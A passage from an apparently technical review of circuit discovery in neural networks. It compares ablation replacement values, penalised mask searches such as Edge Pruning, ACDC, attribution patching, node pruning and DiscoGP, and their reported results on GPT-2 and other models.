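A single search can meet both requirements if its loss adds the two objectives together. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the circuits found by this combined search damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by a preserving search. On their own, the circuits from the combined search reproduced the model about as well as those from the preserving search.

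### Which question each method addresses

Most circuit searches are preserving searches, like Wang and colleagues' test of faithfulness, so they can miss backup units.

GAN Dissection's causal effect is harder to classify, because it compares forcing units on with forcing them off. Suppose units A and B are both active at the half of the training locations that contain the object, and both inactive at the other half. If either unit is enough to produce the object, forcing A on adds it, but forcing A off doesn't remove it. If the object needs both units, forcing A off removes it, but forcing A on doesn't add it. In both cases A alone has an effect of 0.5 and the pair has an effect of 1, so a light penalty keeps both units.

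This is an advantage over either search alone, but we can't tell from the learned weights which case applies. Because the other units in the layer keep running, GAN Dissection never tests whether the chosen units could produce the object by themselves. Sometimes they can't, as with the door units, because whether a door appears depends on the surroundings.

The units to look for depend on the edit. Erasing a tree in GANpaint requires a set of units whose removal eliminates the tree, so removing only one of a redundant pair is not enough. Removing knowledge from a language model requires finding both the units to remove and the units to keep, because the model's other abilities should survive. *CLUE* (2025), a method for such unlearning, finds one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain. It treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the forget circuit and as AND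 gates in the retain circuit. Because an OR gate turns off only when all its inputs are off, and an AND gate stays on only when all its inputs are on, the edit must switch off every contributor to the unwanted behaviour and keep every contributor to the rest.

### Twenty units in a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues (2020) tested the same sets of units both by keeping them and by removing them. They used VGG-16, an image classifier rather than a generator, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units.

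To choose 20 units for each kind of scene, they set each unit to zero in turn, measured how far accuracy for that scene fell on the training images, and took the 20 with the largest drops. This method used no penalty or mask. They then tested these sets on separate images without retraining the network. Accuracy for a scene is how often the network correctly tells it apart from all other scenes in a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

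| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the full network scores 31.4 points above that on ski resorts. Keeping only the 20 most important units preserves 27.7 of those points (88%), while removing them leaves 3.5 (11%). Across all 365 scenes, removing each scene's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

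The same 20 units therefore come close to passing both tests. They might not have, because Bau and colleagues ranked units by removing them one at a time. Two units that can substitute for each other would both have ranked low and stayed in the network when the top 20 were removed. Since accuracy fell almost to chance, few such pairs can have remained. But a set that passes both tests may still be larger than either test requires. Finding the smallest set that preserves accuracy and the smallest set whose removal destroys it would have taken two more searches.

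Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important units can improve accuracy for a scene, so a reduced network may have high accuracy without reproducing what the full network does.

### Damage from the replacement value

Zero is a reasonable replacement in this classifier because its units output zero whenever they detect nothing. In other networks, zero can be a very unusual value. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9.8 and 10.2. The unit carries almost no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to a value near 10. Setting it to zero could badly disrupt those layers and make the unit look important, while setting it to its mean of 10 would do almost no harm.

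The mean can be unnatural too. If a unit's activation is always either −5 or 5, its mean of 0 never occurs in normal operation. An activation from another input is a value the unit does take, but it may conflict with the other units' activations.

Ablating a unit can harm a model's output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information, and spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the replacement. Suppose a classifier sees two equally likely inputs with different labels and relies on one unit to tell them apart. Without the unit's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the unit instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The extra loss comes entirely from the replacement value.

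Spoofing distorts both kinds of penalised search. A preserving search may keep an uninformative unit because replacing it increases the loss by more than the penalty for keeping it. A destroying search may select a unit because its replacement disrupts later layers, even if the behaviour never depended on that unit.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the choice matters. They ablated randomly selected neurons inside the attention heads of three text models and an image classifier, and compared replacement values. They also tried each neuron's most common activation, which they call peak ablation. The accuracies with half of these neurons ablated were:

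| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Value from a random input | 26.0% | 27.0% | 18.6% | 39.3% |

The random inputs here were random characters or pixels, which may make this the harshest option. Most of the neurons have activations centred on zero, so the first three replacements are often similar. No single value was best for every model.

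Many circuit studies take replacement activations from a counterfactual input, which changes only the relevant detail. A sentence with two names gets different names in the same places. In "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", the first year becomes 1801, so that nearly any completion is valid. The replacement is then consistent with most of the sentence and causes less spoofing. But someone has to design such inputs for each task, and they work best when their words line up with the original's. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. A counterfactual activation may also leave useful information in place, since it still depends on the original sentence.

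### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing a unit with the constant that does the least damage. Let M(X) be the model's normal output on input X, and M_A(X, a) its output when component A has the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where E is the average over the inputs for the task. The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's, not from the correct answers. An ablated model can't get a lower loss than the full model by being right more often.

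Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest average loss, and no other replacement that is independent of the current input can do better. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw of constants. If g(a) is the average loss with the constant a, the expected loss of a random draw is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. For example, if g is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 at three equally likely values, drawing at random gives an expected loss of about 0.37, while always using the second gives 0.2. Optimal ablation therefore does at most as much damage as using zero, the mean or an activation from an independent input. The argument doesn't cover counterfactual activations, because they depend on the current input.

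All replacements of this kind remove the unit's information completely, so any loss above the minimum must come from spoofing. Some spoofing can remain even at the minimum, because a unit that always carries precise information may have no neutral value. When later layers are linear and the loss is squared distance, the optimal constant is simply the mean. Otherwise no formula gives it, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the value by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one. (De Cao and colleagues also learned their replacement values, but to flip a prediction rather than to disturb it as little as possible.)

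They compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task with two names and ablating one component at a time:

| Replacement value | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Another input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
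| Counterfactual input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, the replacement therefore accounts for at least 89% of the apparent importance under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation. The counterfactual loss is close to the optimal loss for a typical component but more than eight times as high on average, so a few components must account for most of the difference.

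### Uniform gradient sampling

To find whole circuits, Li and Janson search over the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small. A mask value of 1 keeps a connection, and 0 gives it the replacement value. They avoid an L1 or L2 penalty on the mask values because the values could then settle between 0 and 1. Instead, they use uniform gradient sampling, the method described earlier, to learn a probability θ that each connection belongs in the circuit. The method uses slopes at random intermediate mask values to estimate the effect of switching a connection.

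For every input, the method draws a mask value α for each connection. With w = θ(1 − θ), the draw is:

- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w;
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2;
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

At θ = 0.5, a connection gets an intermediate value in 25% of draws, is fully on in 37.5% and is fully off in 37.5%. At θ = 0.9, it gets an intermediate value in 9% of draws, is fully on in 85.5% and is fully off in 5.5%. Uncertain connections are therefore tested at partial strength most often, and those with θ near 0 or 1 rarely are. The average of α is always θ.

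For each connection, the method averages the slope of the loss over the inputs where α was intermediate, adds the slope of the penalty, and updates θ. The penalty counts connections and gives extra weight to those attached to components with few other connections in the circuit, which favours circuits with fewer components. The search also learns the replacement constants, using the same constant for a component at every position in the sentence.

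With counterfactual replacements, the search found a circuit for the task with two names that had 385 connections and a loss of 0.220. ACDC, an earlier method that tests connections one at a time, needed about twice as many connections to match that loss. At a similar size, its best circuit had almost twice the loss.

The replacement value mattered at least as much as the search method. At 1,000 connections, circuits that used optimal constants as replacements had 32% lower loss than those that used counterfactual values, 62% lower than those that used means, and 88% lower than those that used activations from other inputs.

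Using optimal constants also changed how good the manually built circuits appeared. With the other replacements, the search found circuits for the two-name task that were smaller than the manual one and had 84 to 85% lower loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29%. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits contain the important components and that spoofing made them look worse than they were under earlier methods.

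Another possible explanation is that learned constants help the circuit. Li and Janson concede that the constants may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think a model would have few of these for a complex task. Optimal constants therefore make a preserving test more lenient. They make a destroying test stricter, because a set then counts as essential only if no constant replacement can restore the behaviour.

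### Tracing several components at once

Some experiments need a misleading replacement. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the set of components that most changes a chosen measure when the components' values are replaced with those from another prompt. In one example, the original prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the other prompt changes "she" to "he". The measure tracks how the model's preference shifts between "could pay with cash", which fits a gender stereotype, and "had completed the repair", which goes against it.

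Here a component with a mask value of 1 takes its value from the other prompt, and one with a mask value of 0 runs as usual. Intermediate values mix the two, which Yan and colleagues call a soft intervention. This is closer to a destroying search than to a preserving one, because the unselected components keep running. If either of two heads can carry the gender information, the search has to select both.

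The user sets the maximum number of components, S. If ℓ is the measured effect and m the mask, the search minimises

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i).

The first term falls as the effect grows, and the fraction keeps very large effects from producing unstable gradients. The second is an L1 penalty. The third is zero when every m_i is 0 or 1 and largest when they are all 0.5. The second and third terms together push a weight m_i down when it is below ½(1 + λ₁/λ₂) and up when it is above. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2, the turning point is 0.75. (The published gradient has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would make a stronger L1 penalty favour selection.) Both λ₁ and λ₂ rise gradually during training. After each pass through the data, the program selects every component whose weight is above 0.5, and it stops once at most S components are selected.

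Yan and colleagues compared this method with three others. Top-k ranks components by their individual effects, greedy search adds the best component at each step, and the random method takes the best of 1,000 random sets. The effects for the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a set of sentences for testing gender bias, were:

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
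|---|---|---|---|
| Best random set | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Penalised mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The mask came close to greedy search in less than a hundredth of the time. Its advantage over top-k comes from interactions between heads, which a ranking of individual heads can't take into account. In GPT-2 small, intervening on two heads together often had a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. With 10% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B, top-k had a larger effect on WinoGender than the mask (0.450 to 0.366), although Yan and colleagues claim that the mask beat top-k for every model and size. With 40% of the heads, the mask had an effect of 2.449, far above top-k's 0.366.

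Even 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium is about 38, more than most people would call a few. When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and MLP neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons, which far outnumber heads and have a stronger combined effect. They then treated all the neurons in a layer as one component. With a limit of ten components in LLaMA-13B, the search selected eight heads and two MLP blocks for a task that tests how a model links variables to values.

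The measured bias in GPT-2 medium rose almost exponentially as the search added more individual MLP neurons. The measure is a ratio of probabilities, so it can become very large when the probability of the stereotyped continuation falls close to zero for any reason. Mixing activations from two prompts across thousands of neurons could disrupt the model enough to cause this, even if few of those neurons carry information about gender.

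## Penalised masks for finding circuits in language models

Many searches on language models put the mask on the connections between components, because a list of heads and neurons doesn't show which pass information to which. The sparsity penalty then favours circuits with few connections. In this section, a mask value of 1 keeps a unit or connection, and 0 removes it or replaces its activation.

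### The transformer as a graph

Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components read that sum. If y₀ is the list of numbers that represents the input tokens and y_j is the output of component j, then component i computes

y_i = f_i(y₀ + the sum of y_j over all earlier components j).

Because the input is a sum, we can treat the components as nodes of a graph and each term y_j in the input of i as an edge j → i. Removing node j removes y_j from the input of every later component, whereas removing the edge j → i removes it only from the input of i. An edge mask can therefore keep a head's influence on one later head and cut its influence on everything else.

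Circuit studies usually give each attention head three separate inputs, the query, key and value. The query and key determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. An edge connects an earlier output to one of these inputs, to an MLP block or to the final output. In GPT-2 small, a layer with l layers below it can read from 1 + 13l earlier outputs, which are the input tokens plus 12 heads and one MLP block for each lower layer. Its 12 heads have 36 inputs, so they receive 36 × (1 + 13l) edges. Its MLP block also reads from the heads in its own layer, so it receives 13 × (l + 1) edges. Over 12 layers this gives 31,320 edges into heads and 1,014 into MLP blocks. Another 157 lead to the final output, for a total of 32,491.

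The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Treating every neuron as a node would produce far too many edges to search, so researchers who use edge masks usually treat each attention head and each MLP block as one node.

### Masks on weights

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) tests whether BERT already contains what it needs for a linguistic task, such as labelling parts of speech. An ordinary probe adds a new classifier, which may learn the task on its own. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights, put a hard concrete gate on each weight or neuron rather than on edges, and trained the gates together with a small output layer. A closed gate sets its weights to zero.

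They used the usual penalty for such gates, but kept λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it at its maximum, usually 1. The method, called subnetwork probing, is still used. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains masks with the same loss.

A mask on weights reveals little about how components connect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, applied one to GPT-2 small on the two-name task. The mask kept only 1.87% of the weights, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. But 93.6% of the nodes and all the edges remained, because a node leaves the graph only when the mask removes all its weights.

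### Testing and ranking edges without a penalty

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests edges one by one, working backwards from the last layer. At each edge it substitutes the activation from a corrupted sentence and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge from the circuit. The threshold resembles an L0 penalty, since each edge has to contribute a minimum amount to stay.

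ACDC tests each edge with only the remaining edges in place, so the order of the tests matters. Suppose a behaviour needs either edge C alone or both A and B. If ACDC tests C first, it removes C because A and B still work, and it then has to keep both. If it tests C last, it removes A and B and keeps only C, which makes the circuit half the size. Small losses can also add up. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC could remove 100 edges that each do 0.009 of damage, for a total of 0.9.

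Attribution patching replaces all these tests with one estimate. For an edge with normal activation e and corrupted activation e′, the estimated change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · (slope of the loss at e).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge. The method then ranks edges by absolute value and keeps the top k.

Attribution patching assumes that the loss changes linearly, so its estimates can be badly wrong when components duplicate each other. Suppose a behaviour scores min(1, a + b), where a and b are the signals on two edges and both are normally 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either has no effect and both slopes are zero. Attribution patching therefore ranks both edges last and may drop both, which destroys the behaviour. ACDC would remove the first edge it tests and keep the second. Optimising all the edges together also favours keeping one,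 because removing both raises the loss.

### A gate on every edge

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimise all edges together by gradient descent. They freeze the model and give every edge j → i a gate z_ji between 0 and 1. If y_j is the normal output of component j and ỹ_j is its output for the corrupted sentence, component i receives the sum over all earlier components of

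z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j.

Edge Pruning has to change how the transformer runs. Normally the outputs of all components are added into one residual stream, so a component that reads the stream can't leave out a particular output. Edge Pruning stores the outputs in a list and computes a separate sum for each component that reads them, so one component can receive a head's normal output while another receives its corrupted output.

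The main loss is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The gates are hard concrete, and a second term controls the size of the circuit:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the share of edges removed so far, t is the target share, and λ₁ and λ₂ are Lagrange multipliers. On GPT-2 small, the target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, which removes edges gradually.

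The share of edges removed usually settles a little below the target t, so Bhaskar and colleagues set targets as high as 1.2, or 120% of the edges. Because the search can never reach such a target, it stays under pressure to remove more edges, but the user can't choose the circuit's size just by entering it as the target.

Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node. An edge is open only to the extent that both its own gate and its sending node's gate are open. Closing a node's gate therefore removes every edge that leaves the node.

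At the end, the program turns the soft gates into a hard circuit. It computes the average gate value and searches for a threshold that sets the same share of gates to 1. If the average is 0.03, for example, the threshold has to keep 3% of the gates. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the two-name task with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, leaving roughly 1,100.

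| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A KL divergence of 0 is a perfect match. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69, so the ACDC circuit did worse than chance. With 400 examples, ACDC improved only to 0.88 and took more than 11 hours. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the amount of data because the number of training steps is fixed.

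Edge Pruning also needed fewer edges for the same quality. Its circuit of roughly 390 edges (98.8% removed) matched an ACDC circuit of roughly 1,040 (96.8% removed). The advantage was also large on the task of completing a range of years. It was much smaller on a pronoun task and on a single-template version of the two-name task. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately works well enough on these simpler tasks.

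### Heads that matter only together

The circuit for the two-name task contains S-inhibition heads, which make the name-copying heads less likely to copy the repeated name. They affect the output through those heads, so methods that score each edge separately can undervalue them. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that attribution patching lost some of the S-inhibition heads when it kept few edges.

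Their hybrid first uses attribution patching with a low threshold, to discard only the edges that look least important. It then runs Edge Pruning on the rest, with the attribution scores as starting values for the gates. The size constraint is the one in Edge Pruning. On GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, the results were:

| Method | Match with the manual circuit | Gap between right and wrong name | KL | Seconds |
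|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 69.8% | 3.13 | Not given | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid kept all four S-inhibition heads and took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, with almost the same faithfulness. Gu and colleagues tested it on only one task and one model, and they didn't tune the threshold for the first stage.

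The filter could still fail on duplicates. In the example with min(1, a + b), both edges score zero, so even a low threshold removes both before the joint search begins. The hybrid protects components with weak scores, but not those that score zero because another component can replace them.

### A circuit in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, an older code-writing model with 3,872,820 edges. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They looked for one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three solved examples, to see whether the model uses the same mechanism for both.

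| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 72.5% |

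Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges but comes within three points of the model's accuracy on the prompts used to find it. However, accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit answers one question in ten differently from the model, and some of its errors are offset by questions that it gets right and the model gets wrong.

The two circuits share 653 edges, about 1,700 times the number expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains much of the performance with either kind of prompt. But each circuit loses accuracy on the other kind of prompt, so the shared edges can't be the whole mechanism.

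More than 1,000 edges remain hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region by hand and found two heads that may work as a pair. One, in layer 8, attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it. The other, in layer 10, attends from the second value back to the operator and takes the first head's output as input. Bhaskar and colleagues hypothesise that the two heads together compute the result of the expression.

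### Memory, time and tuning

Optimising all the edges together takes a lot of memory because the program has to store the separate outputs that the residual stream would normally merge. Each CodeLlama search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* avoids most of this by removing nodes instead of edges. It trains 55,465 hard concrete gates for GPT-2 small, on whole attention and MLP blocks, on heads and on individual neurons. The paper compares time and peak memory:

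| Method | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 21 | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP (masks on weights and edges) | 2,926 | 17.6 GB |
| Node pruning | 350 | 6.3 GB |

Attribution patching uses so much memory here because the program loads the whole dataset at once, so smaller batches should reduce memory use. The times for attribution patching and Edge Pruning are identical to those that Bhaskar and colleagues measured on an H100. Node pruning ran on an A100, which is slower, so the comparison may mix machines and understate node pruning's speed advantage.

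Trained masks also need tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues chose a separate target for the node gates on most tasks after a few pilot runs. On a small transformer that reverses lists, the penalty was repeatedly too weak or too strong until they increased training to 6,000 steps. For node pruning, task performance in GPT-2 is stable up to λ = 0.975, then falls sharply. In Llama 3.2 1B the drop comes at about 0.85, so the setting doesn't carry over between models.

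### Fewer nodes but a looser match

The node-pruning search minimises

(1 − λ)(KL divergence + task loss) + λ · (penalty on open gates).

The penalty is the usual one for hard concrete gates, but the program scales the total for each kind of unit so that the thousands of neuron gates don't outweigh the few block gates. The task loss is zero once the right answer scores higher than the wrong one by a fixed margin.

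| Task in GPT-2 small | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP neurons kept (of 36,864) | Accuracy | KL | KL for Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 34 | 9,735 | 95.8% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Pronouns | 32 | 3,291 | 98.4% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Years | 9 | 3,366 | 99.2% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Edge Pruning keeps all 12 MLP blocks on every task, so it removes no MLP neurons. Node pruning removes most of them, but on the first two tasks its circuits match the model's predictions much less closely. It also doesn't always leave fewer edges. If all the remaining nodes in the two-name circuit are connected, 6.3% of the edges survive, compared with 5.2% for Edge Pruning.

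In the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the method kept 58 of 512 heads for the two-name task, mostly in later layers. Some promote the right name and others suppress the repeated one, much like the heads in the GPT-2 circuit found by hand. For the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, the method removed 91% of the heads but only 28% of the MLP blocks.

### Requiring the rest of the model to fail

DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, puts masks on weights and edges and trains both together. It adds random noise to a score for each weight or edge, keeps the item if the result passes 0.5, and uses a straight-through estimator for the slope. The loss has three terms:

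faithfulness loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λ_s · sparsity loss.

The first term is low when the circuit assigns a high probability to the model's own answer. The second, the completeness term, is low when the rest of the model, without the circuit, gives every possible answer the same probability, so it penalises a circuit that leaves out a duplicate. The third is an L1-style penalty equal to the average probability of keeping a weight plus the average probability of keeping an edge.

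| Task in GPT-2 small | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 2.98% | 3.08% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Two names | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Facts, such as capital cities | 2.09% | 3.25% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

On the two-name task, the rest of the model does no better than guessing. On the agreement task, guessing between two words would give 50%, so a score of 26% suggests that the remaining parts still carry relevant information but push towards the wrong word. Each circuit is a small percentage of the model, but GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so each still contains hundreds of thousands or more.

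In the same tests, an ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored only 51.6% on the two-name task, and Yu and colleagues conclude that ACDC's circuits can't do the task on their own. But they set the other edges to zero when testing every circuit, whereas ACDC had selected its edges with corrupted activations as replacements. They defend zero as the stricter choice because corrupted activations were almost identical to normal ones on this task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). High similarity is expected when the sentences differ only in a name, and it doesn't show whether the information about the name survived. Zeros can also disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the task.

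The choice of measure also affects DiscoGP's results. Yu and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.02 on the two-name task, comparing only the probabilities of the candidate answers. The node-pruning paper compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary and reports 6.69 for DiscoGP. DiscoGP's loss rewards a high probability for the model's top answer, so the circuit can give that answer a much higher probability than the model does. Its gap between the right and the wrong name was 8.75, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning. Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit for one task shouldn't have to match the model on irrelevant words. That is reasonable if the behaviour is choosing the right name, but not if it includes the size of the model's gap between the names.

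DiscoGP remains in use. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applies it to speech models, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls DiscoGP's reported results the best among circuit searches.

### Circuits judged only by removing them

In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) look for a circuit and the roles of its nodes at the same time. Each node is a head or neuron with three coefficients, one for being unimportant, one for passing information on largely unchanged, and one for transforming it. A node enters the circuit if the second and third coefficients together exceed the first. The penalty includes the sum of those two, which amounts to an L1 penalty on inclusion. It also includes terms that push each coefficient towards 0 or 1 and make the three add up to 1.

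The method assigns roles by comparing the similarity of each pair of tokens before and after a node. If the similarities change a lot, the node counts as transforming. This measure is crude for individual neurons because a neuron outputs a single number per token and the formula's normalisation keeps only its sign, so two tokens count as either identical or opposite.

Zheng and colleagues tested the circuits on the two-name task and on predicting the last letter of three-letter acronyms. The figures are averages over three runs:

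| Model | Nodes, two names | Accuracy lost on removal | Nodes, acronyms | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76 | 96.0% | 60 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 69.0% | 47 | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16 | 100% | 12 | 100% |

Removing a similar or larger number of random nodes did not lower accuracy. Activation patching, which tests nodes one at a time, found 39 nodes in GPT-2 whose removal lowered accuracy on the two-name task by 70.7%. The Llama result for that task varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

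The search trains the circuit to work with other nodes masked, but the evaluation removes the circuit and leaves everything else running. These scores therefore don't measure faithfulness or show whether 12 nodes in Qwen can predict acronyms by themselves. Removing those nodes might also damage nearly everything the model does. Random nodes are a weak control for that, because most nodes in a large model are individually unimportant. Measuring accuracy on unrelated tasks after the same removal would help show whether the damage is specific to acronyms.

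### Finding a behaviour or building one

Training a mask can create a behaviour that the model didn't have, even when the model's weights are frozen. Cao and colleagues cite Mallya and colleagues, who taught an image classifier new tasks by learning only which weights to switch off. Researchers later used masks in the same way on language models instead of retraining them. Even a network with random weights may contain a subnetwork that happens to do the task. High accuracy from a masked model is therefore not enough to show that the original model works the same way.

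To measure this risk, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on BERT after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words) in one version and randomised them too in the other.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
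| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The scores are accuracies for the first two tasks and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the third. The high score for parts of speech with random layers is unsurprising, since the part of speech can usually be identified from the word alone. For sentence structure, the difference of more than 30 points is good evidence that the trained layers contain something useful. The surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers in the trained model but spread evenly in the model with random layers.

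This control doesn't transfer directly to Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning's loss compares the circuit's predictions with the model's own, and a random model has no meaningful behaviour to reproduce. The control would need a mask trained to give correct answers instead. Matching the model's predictions offers some protection, because a mask that improves on the model raises the loss. Node pruning and S³martCirc weaken this protection by also rewarding correct answers. In GPT-2, S³martCirc's results on the two-name task became much worse without that reward, so the reward strongly influences which nodes the search selects.

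The replacement value matters here as well. The node-pruning paper warns that replacing activations with zeros or averages can lead a search to a new solution that compensates for the unusual activations. Activations from a corrupted sentence support a different answer, so the circuit has to carry the information that distinguishes the two answers. This makes a new solution harder to build, but still possible.

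A mask can also fit chance patterns in its training examples, especially when it has more gates than examples. Edge Pruning trained gates for tens of thousands of edges on 200 sentences, and node pruning trained 55,465 gates on the same number of sentences. Earlier circuit studies often scored a circuit on the examples used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues instead used separate test sets, with 36,084 sentences for the two-name task. But the test sentences came from the same templates, so the results show that the circuit works with new names but don't show whether it works with new phrasing. Accuracy fell in a harder test of each CodeLlama circuit on the other kind of prompt.

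Researchers know the right circuit in advance in a few cases. Tracr turns a short piece of code into a small transformer, so they know exactly which edges the transformer uses. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit perfectly in two such models, one that reverses lists and one that computes how often a letter has appeared. These models have only two or three layers and were built to be simple, so a circuit-finding method should at least succeed on them.

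Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the effect of cutting each edge in the circuit with the effect of cutting the same edge in the full GPT-2. If the mask had built a new mechanism, edges that mattered in the circuit would often have been unimportant in the model. Edges that mattered in the model also consistently mattered in the circuit. Some other edges had almost no effect in the model but a small effect in the circuit, possibly because the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks. They recommend checking any finding about a circuit on the full model where possible.

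## Neurons, learned features and models trained to be sparse

A circuit's size depends on how the researcher divides up the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if every attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, but 2,041 if all the heads in a layer share one input. A circuit of 400 edges is about 1% of the edges in the first case and about 20% in the second.

The choice of units can matter even more, because a behaviour that involves a handful of units in one description may involve thousands in another. Some researchers therefore learn new units from the model's activations. Others have gone back to using the model's own neurons, or have trained new models in which each unit has few connections.

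### New units from a sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of a transformer's activations often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, which researchers call superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so each concept gets a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

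x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

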